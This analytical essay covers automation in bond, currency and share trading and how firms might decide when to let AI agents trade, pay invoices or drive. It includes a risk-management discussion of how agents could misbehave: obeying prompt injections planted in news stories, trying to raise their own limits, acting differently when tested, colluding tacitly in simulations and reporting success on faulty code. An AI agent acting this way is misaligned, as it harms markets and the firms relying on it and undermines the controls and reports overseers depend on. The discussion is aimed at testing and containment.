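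This fits the claim much better. Firms began with trades in which an error would cost little, and automated larger ones as their systems improved. At Morgan Stanley, trades of $5 million or more grew from about 2% of the algorithm's investment-grade volume to 12% in five years. Fund managers seem to have done the same. According to *Wheels in motion*, most have focused on automating small, simple trades, while AllianceBernstein has recently gone further in currencies with a tool that allocates orders among trading algorithms.

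### Errors, missing data and clients' wishes

Tolerance for error could produce these thresholds. Suppose that software misprices one trade in 1,000, that each mistake costs 1% of the trade's value, and that a person would catch every mistake but costs $20 a trade. The person would save an average of $1 on a $100,000 trade, which doesn't justify the $20, and $100 on a $10 million trade, which does. The break-even trade size is $2 million, or $4 million if better software halves the error rate.

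On this account, the dealer needs a rough error rate and a cap on trade size, not proof that the software is reliable enough for every trade. Labour savings can matter as much as errors. Leading bond desks receive about 30,000 requests a day, or roughly one a second over an eight-hour day, which is more than people can answer. *Corporate Bond Dealers Focus on Trade Automation* (McPartland, 2024), which draws on interviews with 26 dealers, attributes the spread of automation to clients who expect nearly instant quotes and to shrinking profits on each trade. In The TRADE's *Automation cannot replace human traders, experts stress*, Karim Awenat, a head of trading at the fund manager Invesco, complained that firms had used automation to hire fewer people, and warned that traders would be out of practice when the automation failed.

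Traders would send 50 million electronically in euros but by chat in Canadian dollars, even though a 1% mistake costs the same in either pair, so the cost of errors alone cannot explain the currency thresholds. The thresholds seem to differ because traders can trade euros more easily without moving the price. Ease of trading also affects the cost of a mistake, because a position that takes longer to sell exposes the firm to larger losses. Bloomberg (2026) reports a similar contrast between ordinary currency trades for immediate delivery, which are mostly automated, and non-deliverable forwards, contracts that settle in cash and are harder to trade.

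Scarce data probably matters too. According to the exchange operator ICE, 68.5% of the 32.3 million US corporate bond trades in 2024 were below $100,000. That gives software about 22 million examples for learning to price small trades. Large trades are rarer and leave poorer records. The currency traders at the London meeting said that small trades produced almost perfect data, while large ones often happened over chat, with unreliable timestamps and no record of the competing quotes. A firm that gives its large trades to people never collects the data it would need to automate them, or to find out whether its software would be reliable on them.

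Some large trades would stay with people even if the software never made a mistake. A fund that wants to sell $20 million of a rarely traded bond may not want to tell five dealers, because those who lose the deal can lower their own prices before the fund has finished selling. Traders at the roundtable that Barnes describes preferred to call one trusted dealer, judge how eager the dealer was, and perhaps discuss a related bond instead. They also said that getting a good price mattered more than speed. *Do humans still have a role in institutional FX?*, in FX Markets, attributes the survival of manual work to clients who keep asking for bespoke service. Traders also told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts*, that human relationships would keep them in work for some time, though they have an interest in this view because it concerns their own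 jobs.

The share of currency trading done electronically hardly moved between 2022 and 2025, although trading software presumably improved. This also suggests that software errors are not the only obstacle to automation. The evidence is weak, because the 2025 survey took place in a month when US tariff announcements had made markets unusually volatile, and traders may have turned to people for that reason.

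On balance, tolerance for error and labour savings explain well why firms automated small trades first. Missing data and the wish to keep large orders private probably explain more about where automation stops, so doubts about reliability account for only some of the human involvement in these markets.

A limit on trade size also offers less protection in high-frequency trading than in bonds. A bond dealer that caps its algorithm at $5 million a trade and trades a few hundred times a day can roughly estimate what one mistake could cost. Knight's unwanted trades in 2012 were small, but there were millions of them. A firm trading shares can start with very small orders and still lose everything if nothing limits the total.

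### The firms that disappeared

The trading firms that regulators and researchers can study today are the ones that survived, which makes the industry look more careful than it was. Suppose 100 firms automate. Half are careful and have a 1% chance each year of a malfunction that ruins them, while the other half are careless and have a 10% chance. After ten years, about 45 careful firms and 17 careless ones are left. An observer would see that 72% of the remaining firms were careful and might conclude that the industry had insisted on care from the start, even though only half of the original firms were careful and 38 had failed.

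Nobody appears to have counted how many high-frequency firms closed or sold themselves after a malfunction. The firm that failed in 16 seconds is known only from a remark by the head of the exchange Eurex at a 2007 conference, and the public account does not name it. Knight survived its loss but then merged with a competitor. The Chicago Fed warned in 2010 that many errors might never become public, because many high-frequency firms were privately held, used secret technology and had no customers to inform.

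Such a count would be hard to interpret because firms also disappear when they are too slow. Six firms won 82% of the London races, so a competitor with excellent controls and a delay of 20 microseconds could have left the business without a malfunction. Competition may therefore have removed some of the most careful firms along with the most reckless. The survivors are likely to be firms that were fast and limited their losses, or were lucky.

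All the firms the Chicago Fed interviewed in 2012 were still in business, yet most of those trading their own money had lost control of an algorithm at least once. They survived partly by luck, whether because a limit worked, someone reacted in time or the faulty orders happened to cost little.

### What remains of the claim

Automated trading of US shares was widespread before anyone had shown that the whole workflow was reliable, and while firms were removing checks to gain speed. However, many firms did test individual strategies before using them, and the exchanges' matching systems had a track record.

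"Containment first" fits bonds and currencies fairly well, since dealers capped the size of automatic trades and raised the cap gradually. It also fits NYSE's cautious start with six shares. It does not fit high-frequency trading in the 2000s, when the available limits were optional and customers sought out brokers that would let them avoid those limits.

High-frequency trading is best described as having learned through losses, but it learned slowly and unevenly. The Market Access Rule had already been in force for a year when Knight had its accident. One firm in the 2012 interviews added checks after an algorithm ran out of control, then had a second runaway because the fix to the first algorithm's code introduced a new bug. When firms kept their accidents secret, their competitors could not learn from them and were left to repeat them.

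The method was tolerable because most of the losses fell on firms that could fail without bringing down the market. In 2003, a clearing bank learned that a customer was insolvent only when the customer telephoned, 47 minutes too late to act. If the customer had been much larger, the bank might not have been able to cover the loss.

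## Deciding how far an AI agent may trade on its own

In a June 2026 speech to central bankers, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but warned that this could change quickly. Her description of current use came from a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, through which market firms agree voluntary standards.

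### Forecasting models, assistants and trading agents

People use "AI trading" to mean three things. The most established is a forecasting model inside a conventional program, like the one behind the 600-share order described earlier. The model outputs only a predicted price, however wrong, and fixed code decides whether and how to trade on it.

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, considers this a less dangerous way to use neural networks than letting them trade. In *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), he understood it to be current practice and cited a Dutch survey in which firms trading their own money widely used machine learning, though mostly simple statistical methods.

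AI agents can also work as assistants. *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents* (Mannix, 2026) describes agents that analyse investments, risks and portfolio choices for human managers. An assistant's mistakes can still reach the market through the people who rely on it. If an agent wrote a faulty order router and an engineer approved it, the router could send bad orders at full speed, so the firm should test and release an agent's code as carefully as code written by people.

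A trading agent chooses and sends trades. Its owner gives it a goal, such as growing a portfolio, and it works out what to read, what to buy and when. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the FCA published a survey that asked financial firms how much freedom they gave their agents. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the results:

| What the agents may do | Firms using such agents |
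|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

Many firms use agents in more than one of these ways. The survey covers financial services in general, so an agent that acts within restrictions may be handling paperwork rather than sending orders. The Financial Policy Committee concluded in November that firms still made limited use of agents in functions that matter to the whole financial system. In late 2026, then, forecasting models and assistants are in regular use, while trading agents are mostly confined to experiments, contests and small portfolios.

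### What makes a trading agent harder to approve

In slides for *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, the economist Alejandro Lopez-Lira points out that a language model's trading has no clear rules or objective function, unlike classic algorithmic trading. If an agent's only instruction is to make money, it is hard to call any order a malfunction. The firm can address this by listing what the agent must never do, such as borrow money or trade shares outside an approved list.

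Testing is also harder because the agent's answers vary. A conventional program normally makes the same decision given the same data and state, so one replay shows how it handles a recorded situation. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random. Suppose it makes a bad trade in 1% of runs of the same situation. To have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake, testers must run that situation 299 times. Repeating this for 1,000 situations, at five seconds a run, would take one copy of the agent about 17 days.

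Engineers can reduce the randomness, but a model that always gives the same output for the same input may still change its output sharply when the input changes slightly. Hall describes an experiment in which a change to a photograph too small for people to notice made an image classifier confidently mistake a panda for a gibbon. He asks whether a tiny change in market prices could flip a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell". If it did, a supervisor would struggle to tell whether the model had made an error or had found something important in the prices.

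Language models typically take seconds to answer, while the fastest trading firms react in under three microseconds. An agent therefore can't win races to trade at outdated prices. It is more likely to choose parent orders or adjust a strategy's settings, and leave the execution to conventional software. The prices it used may be several seconds old by the time it decides, so a faster system has to recheck them before sending the order.

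Conventional software can take only the kinds of action its programmers wrote. An agent with free use of a computer could write a new program, send an email or try to change its own limits. Pre-trade controls apply only to orders, so they would not catch any of these actions.

Outsiders can also manipulate what an agent reads. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and US share prices fell sharply for a few minutes. Software that trades on news has long been at risk from false reports. A language model is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which it obeys instructions hidden in a news story, such as an order to sell everything immediately.

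Many firms will rent a model that its supplier may change without telling them. RTS 6 requires new tests after a substantial change, but a firm can't retest for a change it doesn't know about. It can ask the supplier for a version that won't change, but suppliers eventually retire old versions.

Finally, firms that share a model may make the same mistake together. Suppose 50 firms each have a 1% chance per day of wrongly selling a $10 million holding. If their mistakes are independent, one firm does this every two days on average, and five or more almost never do it on the same day. If they all use one model that fails on the same input, all 50 sell on the same day two or three times a year, for a total of $500 million each time. Each sale could still be within the seller's own limits. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned in November that common technologies and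 providers were deepening the connections between financial firms, and that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control single agents and groups of them.

### Simulated markets

Central banks have started to study this last problem. In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are building a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. They will compare the models, under the same controlled conditions, with managers that follow fixed rules. According to a one-page outline of the project, they also want to find out what makes agents behave alike, whether this amplifies shocks, and what might change it.

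The project began in June 2026 and was still under way in November, so it can't yet show whether agents herd. Its results will depend on which models the researchers choose and how they word the instructions. If every simulated manager uses the same model and instructions, some herding is almost inevitable. The researchers would learn more by varying how many managers share a model and measuring how much the herding changes.

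Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock market with a persistent order book, partially filled orders and dividends. Competing language models traded in it with different strategies, information and starting wealth. The models consistently followed the strategies he gave them. This is encouraging for a firm that wants to control an agent through written instructions, but it also means that firms with similar instructions could trade alike.

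Hall also worries about collusion. He cites simulations by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji in which AI traders learned, without being told to collude, to earn almost as much as a full cartel in some conditions. When prices contained little random noise, each trader learned to hold back unless a price change triggered a more aggressive response. When there was a lot of noise, the traders learned to trade too cautiously. In both cases prices reflected less information and the market became less liquid. A pre-trade control would not detect either behavior, because each order looks normal by itself.

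### Trials with real money

Some agents have traded with real money. Lopez-Lira's slides mention language-model strategies managing 50 million, without giving the currency. The best-known public test is Alpha Arena, a contest run by Nof1. For 17 days in October and November 2025, six language models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000. Alibaba's Qwen gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%. The models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI lost about 31% to 63%.

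Luck could easily explain the winner's result. The models could borrow to enlarge their positions, so their accounts moved a lot. Suppose an account traded without skill typically moves 5% a day. Over 17 days it typically moves by 5% × √17, or about 21%, and it has roughly a 14% chance of gaining 22% or more. If six such accounts trade independently, the chance that at least one does this well is about 60%. If a model earned an average of 0.5% a day, distinguishing this from luck would take about 400 days.

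The contest is even weaker evidence about malfunctions. Running for 17 days without one would show, at 95% confidence, only that a model malfunctions less than about once every six days. The large losses don't prove that the models malfunctioned. The $10,000 accounts were too small to move prices noticeably, and all six models traded through the same 17 days, so the contest can't show how an agent would behave at full size or in a crash. It also can't show much about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable.

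It does illustrate the value of containment. A firm that switched off any account after a 10% loss would have stopped at least the four big losers without needing to know why they were losing.

### Whether a person can approve every action

Breeden said in her speech that keeping a human in the loop for every action an agent takes is "unlikely to be realistic", and that existing rules did not anticipate autonomous agents. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, described her remark about the rules as a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. Breeden still wants a person to be accountable for each model. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal, she compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and behave differently when nobody is watching.

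Her doubt has a different basis from the objection to human approval in high-frequency trading, which is that approving an order takes longer than the opportunity lasts. Suppose an agent sends an order every five minutes, or 78 in a 6.5-hour trading day. If each approval takes 30 seconds, one person can approve all of them in 39 minutes. A firm with 200 such agents would need 20 people approving orders full-time. The obstacle is the cost of staff, which a firm can reduce by having people approve only large orders. Approving every step an agent takes before it trades, such as opening a document, would be much harder.

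Approval can also fail when there is time for it. A Citigroup trader, for example, clicked through 711 warnings. A person might be even more inclined to approve a trade if an agent gives a fluent explanation for it.

Breeden suggested that regulators may also need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. Her colleagues are exploring this and other remedies, such as building public policy aims into agents' objectives. A switch that stopped only agents would require exchanges to know which orders came from them, and it might remove buyers when they were most needed, as automatic pauses did in the flash crash of 2010. If it stopped everyone, it would resemble existing circuit breakers, which work best on sudden falls that have no basis in news.

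In 2024 Hall described trading agents as a future risk that he was not yet seeing in the market. He wanted firms to test agents in simulated markets with other agents, monitor them constantly, and give them stop-loss limits and a kill switch. He would hold managers responsible for anything an agent did, even if it behaved differently from the simplified explanation they had relied on. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

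On 11 November 2026, Hall returned to the subject in "Principals and Agents", a talk listed in the Bank of England's *Speeches*. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports his warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. These concerns are close to those he raised in 2024, but by then the Financial Policy Committee was examining agents that firms had begun to deploy.

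The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026) that delegating to an agent differs from earlier algorithmic trading in more than sophistication. Agents can learn how people think, but people may be unable to translate an agent's decisions into any concepts they have, so an agent with the wrong objective could go undetected. He recommends dividing markets so that one part, still run by humans, can serve as a fallback.

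Firms already use neural networks they can't fully explain, and a position limit works whatever the reason for an order. This is a good defense of AI agents where a single firm's losses are concerned, but it doesn't address collusion or many agents selling together, because position limits inside each firm don't detect either.

So far, the US futures regulator (CFTC, 2026) has scheduled a public forum on AI and "agentic finance" for 28 October 2026, the first in a series on how to encourage responsible innovation while protecting markets. The forum creates no rules, but exchanges' pre-trade controls already apply to an agent's futures orders. The CFTC's 2020 principles cover testing inside trading firms in much less depth, and most of the new work on agents would have to happen there.

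### How soon agents might trade

The traders who told St. Clair that human relationships would protect their jobs also called agents "a long way off", partly because an agent might go rogue. The survey figure of 2% for broad autonomy fits their view of the present, but it does not show how fast that figure will change.

There are good reasons to expect faster adoption. Breeden notes that the length of software tasks leading models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024. *Agentic risk management could arrive 'sooner than we think'* (Lipsky, 2026) reports the view that models can already do risk management work, but that banks lack the platforms and governance to run agents safely. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* describes a global survey in which over half of financial firms were experimenting with agents and about 21%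 had moved beyond pilots. The law firm thinks the latter are mainly technology companies that build rules and risk limits into their products and use agents for repeatable tasks.

Competition could speed up the move to AI agents. Hall expects capital to move to whichever traders perform best, as it did when software took over fast trading. Early in his career he raced other people to trade on economic data as it came out, and he now thinks no sensible person would expect to make money that way. High-frequency firms facing this kind of pressure did not wait for proof of reliability, so the lack of good governance at banks may not delay agents for long. But agents first have to make more money than the alternatives, and there is still little evidence that they do. They will probably take over small trades in liquid markets well before they negotiate large bond sales.

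### Approving one agent

Suppose a firm wants an agent to trade shares in 50 large American companies using news and company reports. The agent may send one order every five minutes, worth up to $10,000. It may hold $200,000 of shares in total and $20,000 of any one share, and it can't borrow or sell short. A conventional router executes its orders.

| Control or test | What changes for the agent |
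|---|---|
| Price collar, order size, duplicate check | Nothing |
| Position limit and capital threshold | Nothing, as long as they use their own position record |
| Message-rate limit | Only the setting, which can be far lower |
| Kill function | It must also cut off the agent's access and stop any program the agent has started |
| Records of who sent each order | They must also identify the model version and its instructions |
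| Replay of recorded markets | Engineers repeat each situation hundreds of times |
| Retesting after changes | It must cover changes made by the model's supplier |
| Hidden instructions, misuse of tools, behaviour when unwatched | Engineers need new tests |

The order limits used in high-frequency trading can also be used for AI agents, because they work the same way whatever produced the order. The legal duties still apply too, since ESMA applies its existing rules to AI. The tests have to change more, because they must cover the agent's decisions as well as its orders. Mannix (2026), in *Why AI agents are like staff you can’t trust*, argues that risk managers need to be more adversarial because of the uncertainty in these systems.

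Engineers could test whether the agent obeys hidden instructions by planting them in 299 news stories. If it obeyed none, they could claim with 95% confidence that such attacks succeed less than 1% of the time. A real attacker would search for an attack that works, so the true risk could be much higher. The firm should assume that an attack will eventually succeed and check how much it could cost. Someone who tricked this agent into buying a worthless share could take at most $20,000 at a time, because of the limit on each share.

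Engineers should also give the agent an account that can submit orders to the router but cannot change limits or move money. They can then have the agent try to raise its own limits and check that the system refuses. The result depends on the account's permissions, so it still holds when the supplier updates the model, provided that nobody changes those permissions.

It is harder to test whether the agent behaves the same way when it is live. Breeden refers to evidence that some models act differently when tested, and Hall wants tests that distinguish an agent that values the rules from one that only avoids getting caught. The firm could replay yesterday's live data through the agent many times, with nothing to mark it as a test, and check whether yesterday's real orders fall within the range the replays produce. A large difference would be a reason to stop, but a close match would be only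 weak reassurance because the agent might have had no opportunity to misbehave that day.

The firm then has to decide how often it can tolerate a malfunction. Suppose the agent earns an average of $100 a day more than the next best arrangement, before malfunction losses, and an automatic stop normally limits the loss from a malfunction to 1%, or $2,000. In one malfunction out of 50, prices jump past the stop and the firm loses 10%, or $20,000. The average loss per malfunction is $2,360, so the firm breaks even at one malfunction about every 24 days. Without the stop, if every malfunction cost $20,000, it would break even at one every 200 days.

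If the supplier replaces the model every four months, the firm gets about 80 trading days of evidence on each version. If no malfunction occurs in those 80 days, the firm can be 95% confident that the rate is below one malfunction in 27 days. With the automatic stop, that is just enough evidence, but the firm would finish collecting it only as the version was being replaced. Without the stop, the firm would need 598 days without a malfunction, more than seven times as long as the version lasts.

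Order size determines whether a person should also approve each trade. In the earlier example, a mistake costs 1% of the trade and a person's check costs $20, so checking a $10,000 order is worthwhile only if more than 20% of orders are wrong. For a $1 million order, the threshold is 0.2%. The firm could therefore reasonably let this agent trade alone within its small limits, start each new version with even smaller ones, and require a person's approval for anything much larger.

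## Applying the trading test to AI agents in other work

Some features of trading made it easier to delegate to software, regardless of the software's quality. A trading firm sends huge numbers of orders, can measure its mistakes in money, and can limit its losses. A company that wants an AI agent to pay bills, drive cars or renew prescriptions can check whether its own work has the same features.

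### Six questions

| Question | How well trading does |
|---|---|
| Can a machine detect an error quickly? | Comparing the firm's records with the exchange's reveals many faults within seconds |
| Is the loss measurable? | Yes, in money and usually on the same day |
| Can the firm cap its exposure? | Yes, with hard limits on each order and on the total position |
| Is stopping safe? | Usually, though it can leave the firm with an unhedged position |
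| Are there enough repetitions to estimate the failure rate? | Yes for ordinary days, but not for days of market stress |
| Does the party that gains also bear the loss? | Mostly, up to the firm's capital, after which brokers and other traders pay |

Detection, caps and safe stopping determine how much one malfunction can cost, and strength in one can partly make up for weakness in another. For example, if a company can detect errors only once a month, a low enough cap may still keep them affordable. The company also needs enough repetitions to tell how often malfunctions happen. Even if it knows how often they happen and how much each can cost, it may delegate too much if someone else bears the losses.

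The table leaves out speed, which gave high-frequency firms a reason to delegate but made delegation no safer.

### Ten thousand invoices

Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices a month. An AI agent matches each one to an order and approves the payment. Having a person review a decision costs $3. The agent gets 1% of invoices wrong, and each error costs $2,000 on average. Assume for now that review catches every error.

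| Arrangement | Cost of review | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Delegate everything | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Delegate only the 7,000 small invoices | $9,000 | $7,000 | $16,000 |

Delegating everything saves $30,000 but loses $200,000 to errors. By the break-even rule, it would be worthwhile only if the agent's error rate fell below $3 ÷ $2,000, or 0.15%.

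The third row assumes that an error on a small invoice costs an average of $100. If the company delegates only those invoices, it loses $7,000 to errors but saves $21,000 on review, a gain of $14,000 a month with the same agent and error rate. The remaining 3,000 invoices account for $193,000 of the $200,000 in potential losses, or about $6,400 an error, so reviewing each of those invoices for $3 is well worth the money.

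Invoices arrive often enough to test an agent quickly. An agent that handled 1,996 invoices without an error would show, at 95% confidence, that its error rate was below 0.15%. The company receives that many in about six days. For the small invoices, 99 without an error would be enough, because their break-even error rate is 3%.

Reviewers miss some errors. If they caught only 80%, reviewing everything would cost $30,000 plus $40,000 in missed errors, and the break-even rate would rise to about 0.19%. Careless review therefore makes delegation look better than it should, and the company might save more by improving the review than by delegating.

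The averages also don't account for a single fault that repeats across many invoices. If a fault made the agent pay all 7,000 small invoices twice, at $300 each, the company would be short $2.1 million until it recovered the money. A hard limit on total daily payments would limit the loss, as a position limit does for a trading strategy. A dishonest supplier might also learn that nobody checks small invoices and split a large one into many. The company could review a random 5% of the small invoices for $1,050 a month. It would expect to find three or four errors. Ten or more would suggest that the error rate had reached about 3%, at which point delegation no longer saves money.

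Suppose a better agent gets 0.5% of all invoices wrong, but four-fifths of the cost falls on suppliers who are paid late or customers who are overcharged. The company's own loss is then $400 per error, and its break-even error rate is 0.75%. It saves $30,000 by delegating everything and loses $20,000 to errors, so it comes out $10,000 ahead. Outsiders lose $80,000, which makes the arrangement bad overall, but the company's accounts would not show this.

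### Measuring an agent's reliability

Suppose two agents have the same average success, each completing 60% of its tasks. One always succeeds on the same 60% and always fails on the rest, so a company can learn which tasks to keep for people. The other has a 60% chance of success on every task, so the company can never tell which results to trust. If testers run each task five times, the unpredictable agent will succeed at least once on 99% of the tasks but succeed every time on only 8%. The predictable agent will score 60% on both measures.

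*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) turns this difference into a score. If an agent succeeds on a proportion *p* of its runs at a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, and three out of five score 0.04. Five failures out of five also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside average success.

Rabanser and colleagues also test whether an agent knows when it is likely to be wrong. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks about which it reports 80% confidence. But an agent that reports 70% confidence in everything and succeeds 70% of the time is also perfectly calibrated, and its confidence doesn't help a user decide which results to check. For that, the agent has to be more confident on the tasks it gets right than on the tasks it gets wrong. They call this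 discrimination.

Good discrimination could help the invoice company. Suppose the agent marks 2,000 of the 10,000 invoices as doubtful, and these contain 90 of the 100 errors. Reviewing only the doubtful invoices costs $6,000, and the ten missed errors cost $20,000. The total of $26,000 is less than the cost of reviewing every invoice, but more than the cost of delegating only the small ones.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, an approach it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve to show how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%. The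 80% horizon is the shorter length at which that chance is 80%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the 50% figure is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, the model always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

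Both horizons are measured at success rates far below what unreviewed work usually needs. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% a low bar and notes that there are no figures for 95% or 99%. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to grow similarly, because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends.

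The shape of the curve gives a rough estimate of the 99% horizon. Suppose an agent's 50% horizon is 40 hours and its 80% horizon is a fifth of that, or 8 hours. If the curve keeps its shape, the 99% horizon is about 12 minutes, and the 99.85% horizon, which the invoice company needs to delegate everything, is a little over a minute. The curve has not been checked against data at these reliability levels, so the figures could be badly wrong, but they show how an agent could complete a week's work about half the time and still be unfit to approve a large payment alone.

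### The newest results

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 research tasks that involved browsing the web and handling files, and 26 tasks that involved serving simulated airline customers. The airline set had 50 tasks, but the test excluded 24 in which earlier researchers had found errors. Each model tried each task five times, then faced reworded instructions, changed data formats and deliberate technical faults.

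Over the 24 months, average success rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the research tasks. Calibration improved noticeably, while consistency remained low. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because a larger model can attempt a task in more ways and varies its approach between runs. Most models handled technical faults well, but many did worse when someone merely reworded the instructions.

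The results were better on the errors that matter most for delegation. The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is discouraging for the invoice company. Rabanser and colleagues keep these violations out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster, so the score doesn't reflect one of the clearest improvements.

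The study has other limits. It gave each model only one set of tools per benchmark, relied on another AI model to judge the violations, and used only 26 tasks, too few to reveal rare failures. The models of late 2026 are also newer than any it tested.

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that agents will become reliable as models become more capable. They accept that an agent that never failed would also be perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from that, and that two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in reliability. They conclude that more autonomous agents should meet a higher standard. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant whose work a person checks, but unacceptable working alone.

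Companies have also begun to measure agents on their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Task | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% in March | 46% in October |
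| Work that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% in March | 35% in October |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | | 79%, August to October |
| Writing code that serves models to users | | 25%, August to October |

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise since March does not measure improvement in the models alone.

None of these percentages is a malfunction rate, because a success rate does not separate minor failures from serious ones. A 25% success rate does not mean that three-quarters of the agents' code reached users and broke something. If an agent gives up or a test rejects its code, the company loses some time and computing. If the agent reports success and nobody notices that the code is wrong, the company could lose far more. A company deciding whether to remove review needs to know how often this second kind of failure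 happens.

Whether 79% is good enough also depends on the alternative. An agent that monitors a training run (the long computation that produces a model) and misses one problem in five can still be useful as an extra alarm, but it would be a poor replacement for an engineer who misses one in fifty. If the agent can also stop the run, false alarms matter too, although engineers can usually restart from a saved copy and lose only the work done since it was saved.

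Models appear to do much better on prepared tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the newest models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came closest, rated "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

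The horizon estimates are imprecise. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for one model, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The speed of improvement is therefore much better established than the current horizon, which a firm needs to know when deciding whether to delegate a task today.

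Ordinary work may also be harder than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons for real research work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. The comparison required converting between different measures, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) supports the same conclusion. The research group Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

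The gap probably arises because METR's original tasks are self-contained and a program can check the answers. Real work often depends on earlier conversations and on judgements that no program can score. A program that checks answers can also catch an agent's mistakes, so the work that agents do best also tends to be the safest for companies to delegate.

### Driverless cars

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Driving has a better human record for comparison than trading does. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles without a driver, and the company reported roughly 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. An earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for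 injuries.

Waymo's own staff took part in these comparisons, and the estimate for serious injuries rests on a small number of crashes. Still, insurance claims are hard for a company to hide, and minor crashes are common enough to measure well. Death rates are much harder to compare, because Americans suffer only about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it has a lower death rate. Waymo had driven half that distance by September 2025, and had changed its software many times in the process.

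A self-driving car can detect a collision at once but may not detect that it has broken a traffic rule. In the autumn of 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses. Some happened after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. The company then recalled the software across its fleet.

Exposure is also hard to cap. A company can limit the number of cars, the streets they use and their speed, but it cannot cap the harm from hitting a pedestrian at $2,000. California therefore limits exposure in stages. A company must test with a safety driver, and then without one, before it may offer the service to the public. It needs a separate permit from another regulator to charge passengers.

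Stopping is less safe for a car than for most trading systems. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which was a safety feature, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

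Waymo's cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent requests at once that the answers came slowly, and some cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service. A company that plans to have people handle an agent's uncertain cases needs enough staff for times when many agents need help at once.

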